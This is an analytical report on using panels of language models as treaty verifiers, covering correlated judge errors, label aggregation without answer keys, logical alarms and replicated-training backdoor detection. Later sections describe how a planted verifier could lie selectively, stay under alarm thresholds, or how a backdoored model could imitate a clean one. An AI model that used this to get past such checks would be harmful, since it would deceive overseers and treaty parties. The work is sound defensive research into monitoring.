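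A more direct check is to swap the names. The treaty body could give state B's experts or verifier the same logs, with state A named as the inspected party. If their reading of "train" then includes fine-tuning, it depends on who benefits. The check is weaker if state B can recognise the case, so it would work best with invented cases, and before a real dispute has made the parties' interests obvious.

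The clarification test can be abused in a different way. State B could propose a far-fetched reading, such as that "train" covers only models for military use, and then point out that the verdict changes under it. Weighting the readings by plausibility reduces the effect of this tactic. Two equally plausible readings that lead to opposite verdicts create 1 bit of ambiguity, but a reading with a weight of 5% creates only 0.29 bit. The parties would still have to agree on the weights, and state A has its own incentive to call a reasonable reading far-fetched.

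Reducing what states can gain by claiming ambiguity would also help. If an unclear clause always meant acquittal, every accused state would argue that the clause is unclear. The treaty could instead require a disputed activity to stop, or continue only under closer monitoring, until the parties agree on a definition. This would cause some delay for a state that sincerely reads the clause differently, but a state would gain little by claiming ambiguity only to keep training.

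## Nine language models as judges: agreement on the same mistakes

Two language models from different companies may not give independent opinions, just as two experts from the same ministry don't. This matters if a treaty body tries to settle a split verdict by asking seven more models and taking a vote. The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority verdict becomes more reliable as the jury grows, until it is almost certain to be right. If verifiers err independently on 10% of cases each, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of cases with three verifiers and 0.09% with nine.

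The weak point is independence. Models have *correlated errors* if they make mistakes on the same cases more often than independent mistakes would coincide.

### From nine votes to two

Kohli measured how much independent information a panel of nine language models contains. Two of the models came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test they judged 1,000 of the ChaosNLI items that ask whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. A model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human answer. Their error rates ranged from 28.2% to 35.6%, which is high partly because ChaosNLI consists of contested items.

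For each pair of models, Kohli computed φ, the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if two models err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors coincide only as often as they would by chance. φ averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs.

The *effective number of votes* is how many independent judges would carry as much information as a given panel of correlated ones. The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten members of one family provides less information than interviewing ten strangers. Suppose each judge's error has variance *v*. The average of *n* independent errors has variance *v*/*n*. If *k* judges have a correlation of φ between every pair, the variance of their average is (*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ). Setting the two equal gives

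n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges and φ = 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes. A second method, which doesn't assume that every pair is equally correlated, gave 2.16.

Adding more judges hardly helps. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. Panels of five had 1.96 votes on average, so going from five judges to nine added only 0.22.

Some of this correlation would exist even among honest, independent people, because everyone makes more errors on hard items. To estimate how much, Kohli drew ten answers per item at random from the human judgements. These draws had an effective number of 5.8, although they were independent. By the same formula, nine draws would have an effective number of about 5.5, which is a fairer standard for the nine models than 9. The models' effective number of 2.18 is still far below 5.5. In another check, Kohli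 shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally, and the average φ fell to 0.060. So the models shared many errors that can't be explained by how hard the items were for people.

The effective number of votes does not measure accuracy. Suppose 3% of recordings come from a chip that misleads every verifier, and on the rest each verifier errs independently 5% of the time. Then φ is 0.36 and nine verifiers have 2.3 effective votes, much like Kohli's panel. One verifier errs on 7.9% of recordings, a majority of three on 3.7% and a majority of nine on 3.0%. Adding verifiers removes the independent errors but cannot reduce the error rate below 3%. Nine independent verifiers with the same individual error rate would have a wrong majority on about 0.03% of recordings.

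### The gap to independent voting

To see what the correlation cost in accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that had the same individual weaknesses but voted independently:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them.
2. For each model and group, count how often the model gives each answer when a particular answer is correct.
3. For each item, draw nine votes independently from these frequencies and take the most common answer. Repeat this 10,000 times.

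The simulated panel was right on 94.0% of items and the real one on 72.0%. Judges that are each right only about two thirds of the time can reach 94% together because their wrong votes are split between two wrong answers. Kohli repeated the comparison on the other two parts of ChaosNLI and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers to a prompt.

| Test | Best single model | Majority of nine | Simulated independent judges | Effective votes |
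|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, main set | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Statements, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Likelier of two explanations | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Better of two answers | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The majority never beat the best single model by more than 0.2 points. A treaty body would need a set of correct answers to identify the best model and use it instead.

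Ambiguity probably inflates the gap on the ChaosNLI items. If people are almost evenly split, the most common human answer is close to arbitrary, and a model that chooses the other answer hasn't made much of a mistake. The simulated judges still find the "right" answer to such items, because step 2 gives each judge some chance of choosing it and step 3 makes those chances independent. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items of the main set where at least 80% of people agreed, and even fewer on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

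### Unanimous and wrong

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. In 26 of the 51 cases, most of the models wrongly chose "contradiction", although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the whole set. The models apparently share a bias toward finding contradictions. However, 36 of the 51 items were in the third of the set on which people disagreed most, so some of these errors are debatable.

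The table shows how often the majority was right for each vote split. The remaining 111 items received votes for all three answers.

| Votes | Items | Majority right | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | almost 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong about once in eleven times, on 29 items. All nine were also wrong on 22 other items, but they split their votes between the two wrong answers. An operator who checked every item on which the models disagreed would have reviewed 681 items and found 251 of the panel's 280 errors.

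### Better weights, prompts and numbers

Kohli gave more weight to the votes of more accurate models, which requires the correct answers, and the panel's accuracy on the main set rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key, lowered it to 70.7%. On the two-explanations test, Dawid–Skene closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting, the most that any stable method closed on any test. A third method gave less weight to models whose errors were correlated. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on the two-explanations test.

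A rule that picked a correct model whenever there was one would have been right on 94.9% of the main set. The weights fail because they give each model the same influence on every item, even though different models are right on different items.

Kohli also tried rewording the question, listing the possible answers in reverse order and making the models' output slightly random, but the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

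Choosing models from different companies also adds little diversity to a panel. Pairs of models from the same company had an average φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. A panel of the best model from each of the seven companies had only 1.93 effective votes.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models. It had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three parts of ChaosNLI, no more than Kohli's nine models had. They also point out that the number depends on the measure. If 60% of people choose one answer, 30% a second and 10% a third, Kohli's count treats a judge who picks the second and a judge who picks the third as making the same error, though they depart from the human answers in different directions. The 32 models were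 worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when measured by how closely their vote shares matched people's, and between 4.2 and 6.5 when measured by how varied their departures from the human answers were. A treaty body could use the vote-share measure to learn how contested a clause is, but Kohli's count is the relevant one for a yes-or-no verdict on a violation.

### Other models and subjects

Kohli's result fits what others have found with larger collections of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

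Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. In the collection of 71 models, the regression predicts about 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average ones. This is a problem for verification, because each state will want the most accurate verifier it can build.

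Kim and colleagues also found one pair of models from different companies that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions on which both were wrong. They know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. If two states' verifiers showed a match like this, the states should ask whether both had started from the same model.

Kim and colleagues then let one model grade others by comparing their answers with its own. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If state A tested state B's verifier by comparing its answers with those of A's own verifier, the test would not reveal errors that both verifiers make.

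Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes three forecasts worth about 1.2 independent ones. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, some of the 0.77 comes from chance in the events themselves. If an event with a 70% probability doesn't happen, every forecaster who correctly said 70% has the same error.

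The test closest to treaty interpretation is about national law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, some of them newer than Kohli's, 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models' most common answer was right on 84.3% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5%, and three other models also did better than the most common answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

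Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. The figure is weak support for that conclusion, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Their analysis of the hardest questions is more useful because it suggests why the models failed together. Some questions depended on a document the models had not received or on a ruling more recent than their training data. Others depended on a contested point of doctrine, and one contained a drafting mistake. Verifiers from rival states could fail together for the same reasons, for example if neither has seen an annex to the treaty. Supplying the annex would fix this problem, which more votes can't do.

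### Choosing judges that fail differently

Panels can still be improved a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and looked for the best swap of one or two members. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and the variety of their errors, by the last of the three measures above, rose by 25% to 56%. The removed models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The strong models had been making the same mistakes, so removing one did little harm. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

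Both kinds of replacement require correct answers, which are scarce under a treaty. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from the models' writing alone. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed each pair of models' answers together and separately. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the space saved measures their similarity. They then adjusted for character frequency, which leaves the similarity in how the texts are ordered.

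On ten sets of test questions, pairs of models that wrote less alike by this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning, and it was negative on all ten sets. The excess of shared failures over chance was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Tieman and Markou allowed for most models being drawn to certain wrong answers, and they still found an excess in every group of pairs.

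The effect is modest, but a treaty body could use the method to compare candidate verifiers without labels. The comparison would be of little use for a verifier that one state built to deceive, since the state could train it to write differently from the others without changing its verdicts.

### Disagreement that still predicts error

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) shows that disagreement within a panel of models can be worth measuring, depending on the question, even though it doesn't reveal errors that the models share. Six language models imitated survey respondents from 12 countries on 60 questions, and Zerhoudi compared the average of their estimates with real survey results. An estimate counted as invalid if it was off by more than ten percentage points, after allowing for sampling error.

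The models' disagreement predicted invalid estimates better for differences between two countries (AUC 0.87) than for single-country results (AUC 0.71). AUC is the chance that an invalid estimate comes with more disagreement than a valid one.

Suppose support for a policy is 50% in one country and 30% in another, and three models estimate it at 58%, 60% and 62% in the first and 38%, 40% and 42% in the second. The models barely disagree about either country, but their estimates are all 8 to 12 points too high. Each model still gets the 20-point difference between the countries right, because it overestimates support by the same amount in both.

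Zerhoudi found that all six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About two thirds of this shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between countries. The rest, 21% of the total variance, differed between countries, and the disagreement measure did not detect it.

Shared error can also be estimated from cases with known answers. Zerhoudi computed the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error in those five countries fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while the models disagreed exactly as much as before.

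Treaty inspectors could use both ideas. They could check whether a site's activity has changed since an inspection confirmed what the chips were doing, rather than estimate how much training took place there. If a new chip makes every verifier overestimate training by the same amount in both periods, the overestimate cancels. The inspection is essential because a site that was cheating in both periods would also show no change. Inspectors could also estimate the shared error from recordings made at other sites with the same chip, provided state B has not altered its own.

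In Zerhoudi's results, agreement among the models was also weak evidence that a comparison was valid. Sending the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement to human respondents reduced the share of invalid ones among the rest from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only those that the survey data could settle. Of all the comparisons left to the models, the data confirmed 24%, contradicted 25% and could not settle the other 51%. Disagreement was also a much weaker sign of invalid estimates when Zerhoudi kept only the option that the models chose most often on each question, with an AUC of 0.61 for differences and 0.35 for single results. An AUC below 0.5 means that the models tended to agree more closely on invalid estimates than on valid ones.

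Other signals can expose some errors behind an agreed verdict. Ba and colleagues combine three of them:

- how evenly the panel's probabilities are divided between the two answers;
- how poorly each judge's confidence matches what the other judges' responses predict for it;
- how much the verdicts shift when the two answers appear in the opposite order or the grading instructions change.

On items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, the combined score separated wrong verdicts from right ones better than vote entropy and three other scores did. This held on all five test collections, though the results on the two smallest were noisy. In one case, the judges were unanimous and wrong, but their probabilities shifted unusually far when the two answers swapped places. About 15% of verdicts were wrong in the half with the safest scores, compared with 27% overall. Treaty inspectors could similarly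 reword the clause or the evidence and recheck unanimous verdicts that change.

### Silence and the lone dissenter

Unanimous agreement among verifiers is only weak evidence that their verdict is right. In Kohli's main test, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent. The figures will differ for other tasks, but a treaty body should not carry out fewer random checks just because more verifiers have approved a site.

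The problem is worse when state B is trying to hide something, because it can test disguises on its own verifier and on any public model. Models tend to share mistakes, so a disguise that fools all of them is more likely to fool state A's verifier too. None of these studies tested deliberate disguise, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A model that disagrees with all the others may be right. In the 178 cases where one model disagreed with the other eight, the majority was wrong 38 times. The lone model was right in at most 38 cases, since it could also have picked the other wrong answer. On 22 questions in the Colombian test, only one, two or three of the 15 models answered correctly, so a rule that discards minority answers would discard the correct ones.

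The weight a dissent deserves depends on the dissenter's evidence. With Kohli's average correlation, eight models count as about 2.1 independent votes. If eight verifiers read power recordings and the ninth reads network traffic, and its errors are unrelated to theirs, an eight-to-one verdict is closer to two against one. The case for an inspection would then be much stronger than if all nine votes were independent.

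A planted dissenter would produce the same eight-to-one vote. If inspectors always deferred to the majority, planting one would be pointless, but they would also ignore honest dissents. If they always acted on a dissent, state B could trigger inspections at will. A dissent should therefore lead to a check that doesn't rely on any of the nine verifiers, such as a site visit, and inspectors should record who was right. One result would prove little about the dissenter, but a record of many disputes would show whether its objections tend to be correct.

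## Finding the unreliable judge without an answer key

A treaty body needs many inspections to build a record of which verifier was right. Until then, it has only the verifiers' votes. Statisticians can estimate each verifier's error rate from the votes alone if they assume that the verifiers err independently. Without that assumption, they can still use arithmetic to show that a group of verifiers can't all be as accurate as required.

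### Estimating the errors and the answers in turn

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate doctors' error rates without knowing the patients' true condition. Their data, described in R Documentation's *anesthesia*, were ratings of 45 patients' health before an operation. Five anaesthetists rated every patient from the same form, and one of them did so three times, several weeks apart.

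The method starts with a guess at the true answers and estimates from it how often each judge errs. It then uses those error rates to work out the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three verifiers classify ten recordings:

| Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| training | training | training | 3 |
| inference | inference | inference | 2 |
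| inference | training | inference | 2 |
| inference | inference | training | 2 |
| inference | training | training | 1 |

The usual first guess is the majority vote, which gives four training recordings and six inference recordings. One round then has two steps:

1. Count the errors against this guess. A missed one of the four training recordings and accused none of the six inference recordings. B and C missed nothing, but each accused two of the six.
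2. Use these rates to recalculate the answers. For the last recording in the table, "training" gets 0.4 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, which is the share of training recordings multiplied by the chance of each verifier's vote. "Inference" gets 0.6 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.067. The probability of training is therefore 0.1/0.167, or 60%.

The other nine answers don't change. In the next round, the last recording counts as 0.6 of a training recording and 0.4 of an inference recording, and its probability of being training drops to 40%. It then drops to 28% and continues towards zero. By the final estimate, A has made no errors, and B and C have each mislabelled three of the seven inference recordings as training.

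So A has overruled B and C. Each of those two made accusations that no other verifier supported, while A never did. If B and C each accuse three in seven innocent recordings at random, they will both accuse a given innocent recording about 18% of the time, or an average of 1.3 in every seven. The one accusation they share could easily be a coincidence.

An estimated error rate of exactly zero is hard to believe when it comes from only ten recordings. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* notes that the 1979 procedure often produces rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the original paper. A common remedy is to add a few imaginary votes to each count at the start.

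Step 2 multiplies the chances of the three votes, which is valid only if the judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. For example, B must be no more likely to miss a training recording when A has missed it. Language models violate this assumption, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered at most about 11% of what Kohli's panel of nine lost to correlated errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) allows for judges whose errors depend on one another, and includes Dawid and Skene's method as the special case in which they don't.

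### How many judges the method needs

Three judges are just enough for yes-or-no questions. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of training recordings and two error rates for each judge.

Even then, two solutions fit the votes equally well (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*). In one, the judges are mostly right. In the other, the "training" and "inference" labels are swapped on every recording, and the judges are mostly wrong. When Ba and colleagues applied the method to language models, they chose the solution that agreed better with the majority vote, a choice that fails if most judges are wrong. A few recordings with known answers would show which solution is correct.

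Two judges are not enough, because their votes give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two language models, but started it from 400 cases that people had labelled.

### A judge that always answers "A"

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an extended version of the method could handle a useless judge. The researchers simulated 1,000 comparisons of two texts, A and B, with A better in 40%, B better in 40% and a tie in 20%. The original judges were a simulated expert, a novice and two language models, one of which favoured whichever text came first. They then added a judge that answered "A" every time.

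The method correctly estimated that this judge answers "A" whether A is better, B is better or the texts tie. The judge's votes then had almost no effect. The average entropy of the estimated answers rose from 0.8176 to 0.8177, and the estimate of the expert's error pattern became slightly more accurate.

This is expected from step 2. If a judge answers "A" with probability 1 whatever the truth is, its vote multiplies the score of every possible answer by 1, which changes nothing. The "always A" judge was right 40% of the time, so an ordinary vote would have counted it as a weak but useful judge.

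The result comes from simulated data and one very crude adversary. The extension also starts by assuming that judges are usually right. When Zhang and colleagues started it with a strong assumption of error instead, its estimate of the expert's error pattern was up to three times further from the truth.

A real panel with a similar problem did worse. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether passages from company accounts "complied", "not complied" or were "not applicable" when checked against clauses of the international accounting standards. The three models agreed on 55.8% of 20,000 pairs of clause and passage, and people labelled almost all the others.

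On these disputed pairs, GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time and matched the human label on only 18.3%. Dawid and Skene's method matched it on 64.1%, the same as a majority vote, while Gemini alone matched it on 73.7%. The human labels are imperfect, since any two of the analysts agreed on only 65.8% of the sample that all three labelled.

Akasukpe and colleagues say the method tied with majority voting because three judges can't determine a full table of error rates for each judge. This seems doubtful, because three judges choosing among three answers give 26 independent numbers, more than the 20 unknowns. The tie is more likely due to the judge that gave nearly the same answer every time, which adds almost no information. The other two judges give only 8 numbers for 14 unknowns. The models' errors were probably also correlated.

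A classifier trained on the human labels reached 82.4%. Most of its advantage came from using the text of each pair, because the most reliable model varied by subject.

### A judge that dissents only when it matters

A planted dissenter would lie selectively rather than answer "inference" every time. Suppose state B's verifier sees 1,000 recordings, half of them of training. It deliberately clears ten on which state B was cheating, catches all the other training, and wrongly accuses ten innocent sites. Its error rate is 2% on both kinds of recording, so it looks more reliable than an honest verifier that errs on 5%.

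The method would then trust the dissenter more than the honest verifier. If one honest verifier says "training" and the dissenter says "inference", and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of training is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 28%

With two honest verifiers that err independently, the figure is 88%. A second honest verifier would correct the verdict, but the dissenter's recorded error rate would still be only 2%.

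The always-"A" judge was easy to isolate because its error pattern was the same in every case. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume this in their model. A selective dissenter violates the assumption, and an average over all cases hides the violation. A treaty body could estimate error rates separately for each state's sites. If half of state B's recordings in this example came from its own sites, the dissenter's miss rate would be 4% there and zero elsewhere. But an honest verifier could produce the same pattern if it met an unfamiliar chip at those sites. The body would also have to guess how to divide the cases, and state B could make its verifier dissent based on something less obvious than the site.

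### Alarms that use only arithmetic

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, asks only which scores are possible given the judges' votes. He makes no assumption about how judges err and doesn't estimate their error rates.

Suppose two verifiers differ on 30 of 100 recordings. Their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so they made at least 30 errors between them. At least one of them made 15 or more errors and is therefore at most 85% accurate. If the treaty requires 90% accuracy from each verifier, we can tell without an answer key that at least one of them has failed on these recordings.

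One can write the same argument as a *linear programme*, a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the numbers of recordings in each row that were really training:

| Verifier A | Verifier B | Recordings | Really training |
|---|---|---|---|
| training | training | 10 | w (0 to 10) |
| training | inference | 30 | x (0 to 30) |
| inference | training | 0 | 0 |
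| inference | inference | 60 | z (0 to 60) |

The numbers of correct answers are

A: w + x + (60 − z)

B: w + (30 − x) + (60 − z)

Together they make 2w + 30 + 2(60 − z) correct judgments, which is at most 170. If both verifiers were at least 90% accurate, the total would be at least 180, so the alarm goes off. The unknown *x* determines how many of the 30 disputed items each verifier got wrong, and it cancels out of the total.

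Corrada-Emmanuel requires each verifier to be accurate on training recordings and on inference recordings separately. Otherwise, a verifier that always answered "inference" could pass if training was rare. If the requirement is 90% on each kind, the verifiers' totals alone are enough to show that A and B can't both pass. A answered "training" 40 times, so it can pass only if between 34 and 44 of the recordings were training. B answered "training" 10 times, so it can pass only if at most 11 were. His program tries every possible number of training recordings and sounds the alarm if none of them lets all the verifiers pass.

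Totals can also hide a dispute. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives the example of two judges that give the same number of each grade but never give the same grade to the same case. Comparing the totals doesn't trigger an alarm, but counting the pairs of votes does.

### Why there are no false alarms

The program tries every set of counts that fits the votes, including the true one. If all the judges met the requirement, the true counts would satisfy every condition and the program would find them. An alarm therefore proves that at least one judge failed, even if the judges' errors are strongly correlated.

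The proof applies only to the cases the judges voted on. If two verifiers each err independently on 10% of recordings in the long run, they will differ on more than 20 out of 100 about a quarter of the time. This would trigger an alarm that requires 90% accuracy, because at least one of them scored below 90% on that batch. To avoid penalising bad luck, the treaty's requirement should be well below the expected accuracy.

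The proof also assumes that each case has a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that an alarm shows only that no answer key exists under which every judge passes. If the disputed recordings all show fine-tuning, and the treaty doesn't define "train", the alarm may be due to the treaty's wording rather than an unreliable judge.

Two verifiers that give the same answers on all 100 recordings must have the same score, but that score could be anything from 0% to 100%, so agreement never triggers the alarm.

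A planted judge can also keep its disagreements below the limit. If it clears ten violations among 1,000 recordings, it adds at most ten disputes, while requiring each judge to be at least 90% accurate allows two judges to disagree on up to 200.

### What the alarm found in practice

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj tried the alarm on three language models that graded a fourth, Google's PaLM 2, on multi-step arithmetic. PaLM 2 had given 281 answers, 44 correct and 237 incorrect. Each grader marked every answer as correct or incorrect, and was required to be right on more than half of the answers in each group.

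| Grader | Marked incorrect | Can pass only if the number of incorrect answers was | Incorrect answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | at least 12 | 57% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 27 | at most 53 | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | at least 188 | 89% | 48% |

Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as incorrect, so if it caught more than half of the incorrect answers, there were fewer than 54 of them. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 47 answers, so if it accepted more than half of the correct ones, there were fewer than 94 correct answers and at least 188 incorrect ones. The two ranges for incorrect answers don't overlap, so this pair set off the alarm. Both models had in fact failed the requirement.

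The pairs that included Claude Haiku did not set off the alarm, although each contained a model that had failed. Mistral Large had missed 89% of the incorrect answers, but the alarm could not detect this by comparing it with Claude Haiku. Anyone who knew that PaLM 2 had got more than 53 answers wrong could have identified Mistral Large as unreliable without a second grader.

The 2025 test used 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of language models' answers that people have compared in pairs. For each comparison, GPT-4 and the collection's creators had chosen the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off if the judges were required to be more than 46% accurate on each of the three true grades.

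His totals don't support this figure. The creators chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. Suppose the first answer was really better in 6 cases, the second in 15, and 4 were ties:

| Grader | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | 5 of 6 right | 10 of 15 right | 4 of 4 right |
| GPT-4 | 4 of 6 right | 15 of 15 right | 3 of 4 right |

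These scores are consistent with both sets of totals, and none is below two thirds, so the alarm should go off only if the requirement is above 67%. An alarm at 50% would have had no logical basis. Its conclusion would still have been right, because GPT-4 matched the human experts on only one of the seven cases the experts called ties.

The mistake doesn't affect the general argument, but it shows that a program can get the arithmetic wrong. In a treaty, each state should run its own version of the program. A state that disputes an alarm can refute it with one table like this, and the other state can check the table by hand.

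### A bad dissenter or a wrong majority

Suppose verifiers A and B agree on 98 of 100 recordings, and C dissents from both of them on 28 of those. On the other two, C sides once with A and once with B. Assume for simplicity that all three are right whenever they agree. The votes still fit very different scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority is always right | 99% | 99% | 72% |
| C is right in half of its 28 dissents | 85% | 85% | 86% |
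| C is always right | 71% | 71% | 100% |

Either C is wrong when it dissents, or A and B make the same mistakes, or some of each. Counting votes can't tell these possibilities apart. With a 90% requirement, the alarm goes off for A and C and for B and C, since each pair differs on 29 recordings, but not for A and B. The same alarms would go off if C were always right, so they don't show that C is the unreliable judge.

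If we assume that at least two of the three verifiers meet the 90% requirement, they must be A and B, because C can't meet it if either A or B does. C is then the one that fails. But the votes can't confirm that assumption.

Dawid and Skene's method would rate C as the unreliable judge with great confidence. With the scores in the first row, the odds that the majority is right on a disputed recording are 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.28 to 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.72, or about 3,800 to 1. This confidence comes from assuming that the judges err independently. If A and B each erred independently on 29% of recordings, they would both be wrong on about 8 and differ on about 41. They differ on only 2, so the method rules out both being often wrong. But if both verifiers started from the same public model, 28 shared errors would be quite plausible.

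If verifiers A and B were built by rival states, state A has no reason to clear state B falsely, so their agreement is good evidence against deliberate deception. It is weaker evidence against a mistake that both would make, such as misreading a new chip. C might have been planted to disagree, or it might be the only verifier that reads network traffic. It might also use a stricter definition of "training", in which case all three could be working correctly.

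An answer key can also be unreliable if one of the parties supplies it, so Corrada-Emmanuel treats such a key as one more judge. If two verifiers agree with each other but comparing them with the key sets off the alarm, either the verifiers or the key may be wrong.

Disagreement between two verifiers can't show which one is wrong, because there is no majority. If they differ on 30 recordings, either one may have made all 30 errors, or the errors may be split between them in any way. An alarm should therefore lead to a joint check rather than an accusation against either state. If both states trust the organisers, control cases can show which verifier is less reliable, because the organisers know the right answers and the verifiers don't.

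## Tampered models: comparing replicas and limiting the harm

Control cases would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a secret ripple, because the organisers wouldn't know which ripple to test. State A could instead examine how state B produced the verifier. Researchers have studied a similar problem in business, where a client pays a cloud provider to train a model and worries that the provider will plant a backdoor. Some of their methods compare models to find the tampered one. Another limits how much a tampered model can influence the answer, without trying to identify it.

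### Repeating parts of a training run

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, propose a method called Replicate Training To Detect. The client chooses the data, the network's design, the training procedure and the starting weights. One provider's server carries out the whole run and returns the weights after every stretch of, for example, 2,000 steps. The client picks some of these stretches at random and has other providers repeat them:

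1. Every server starts from the same weights, trains for the same number of steps and returns the resulting model.
2. The client measures the distance between each pair of returned models.
3. It looks for the most tightly clustered group of distances, which should be those between honest servers. With eight honest servers out of 16, the group contains 28 of the 120 distances.
4. For each server, it tests whether enough of that server's distances could belong to the group. If not, it flags the server.

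The results from honest servers differ only by chance, for example because of the order of the training examples, and these differences stay small over a short stretch of training. A server that plants a backdoor has to teach the model a second task, which moves its result away from the others.

The distance has to measure behaviour. If the client compares weights, a malicious server can train with a very low learning rate so that its weights hardly move and its model looks honest. Jia and colleagues therefore hide parts of some reference images and record how each model's answers change. Two models are close if the same parts of the images matter to both. They also tested malicious servers that knew this measure, and in some cases the reference images, and trained the backdoored model to imitate a clean one. Their models got closer to the honest models, but never within the range of distances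 between honest models.

In the main test, eight of the 16 servers were malicious, each with its own backdoor. Some triggers were visible patches on an image and others were subtle changes to the whole image. Over 15 runs with different settings, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the share of malicious servers identified. The detailed results show that the method caught all 120 malicious servers but wrongly flagged one honest server, which under a treaty would be a false accusation. A stricter threshold would have prevented this error, but the researchers could only know that after seeing the result.

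If the client checks *m* stretches of *k* steps with *n* servers, repeating those stretches takes *m* × *k* × (*n* − 1) additional steps. Suppose an attacker could plant a backdoor in a single step of a run of *T* steps. The chance that this step falls in a checked stretch is *mk*/*T*. The extra computing, measured in full training runs, is therefore *n* − 1 times the chance of detection. For one of the test runs, which had 45 stretches, checking nine stretches with 12 servers would take as much computing as 2.2 extra training runs and give a 20% chance of detection.

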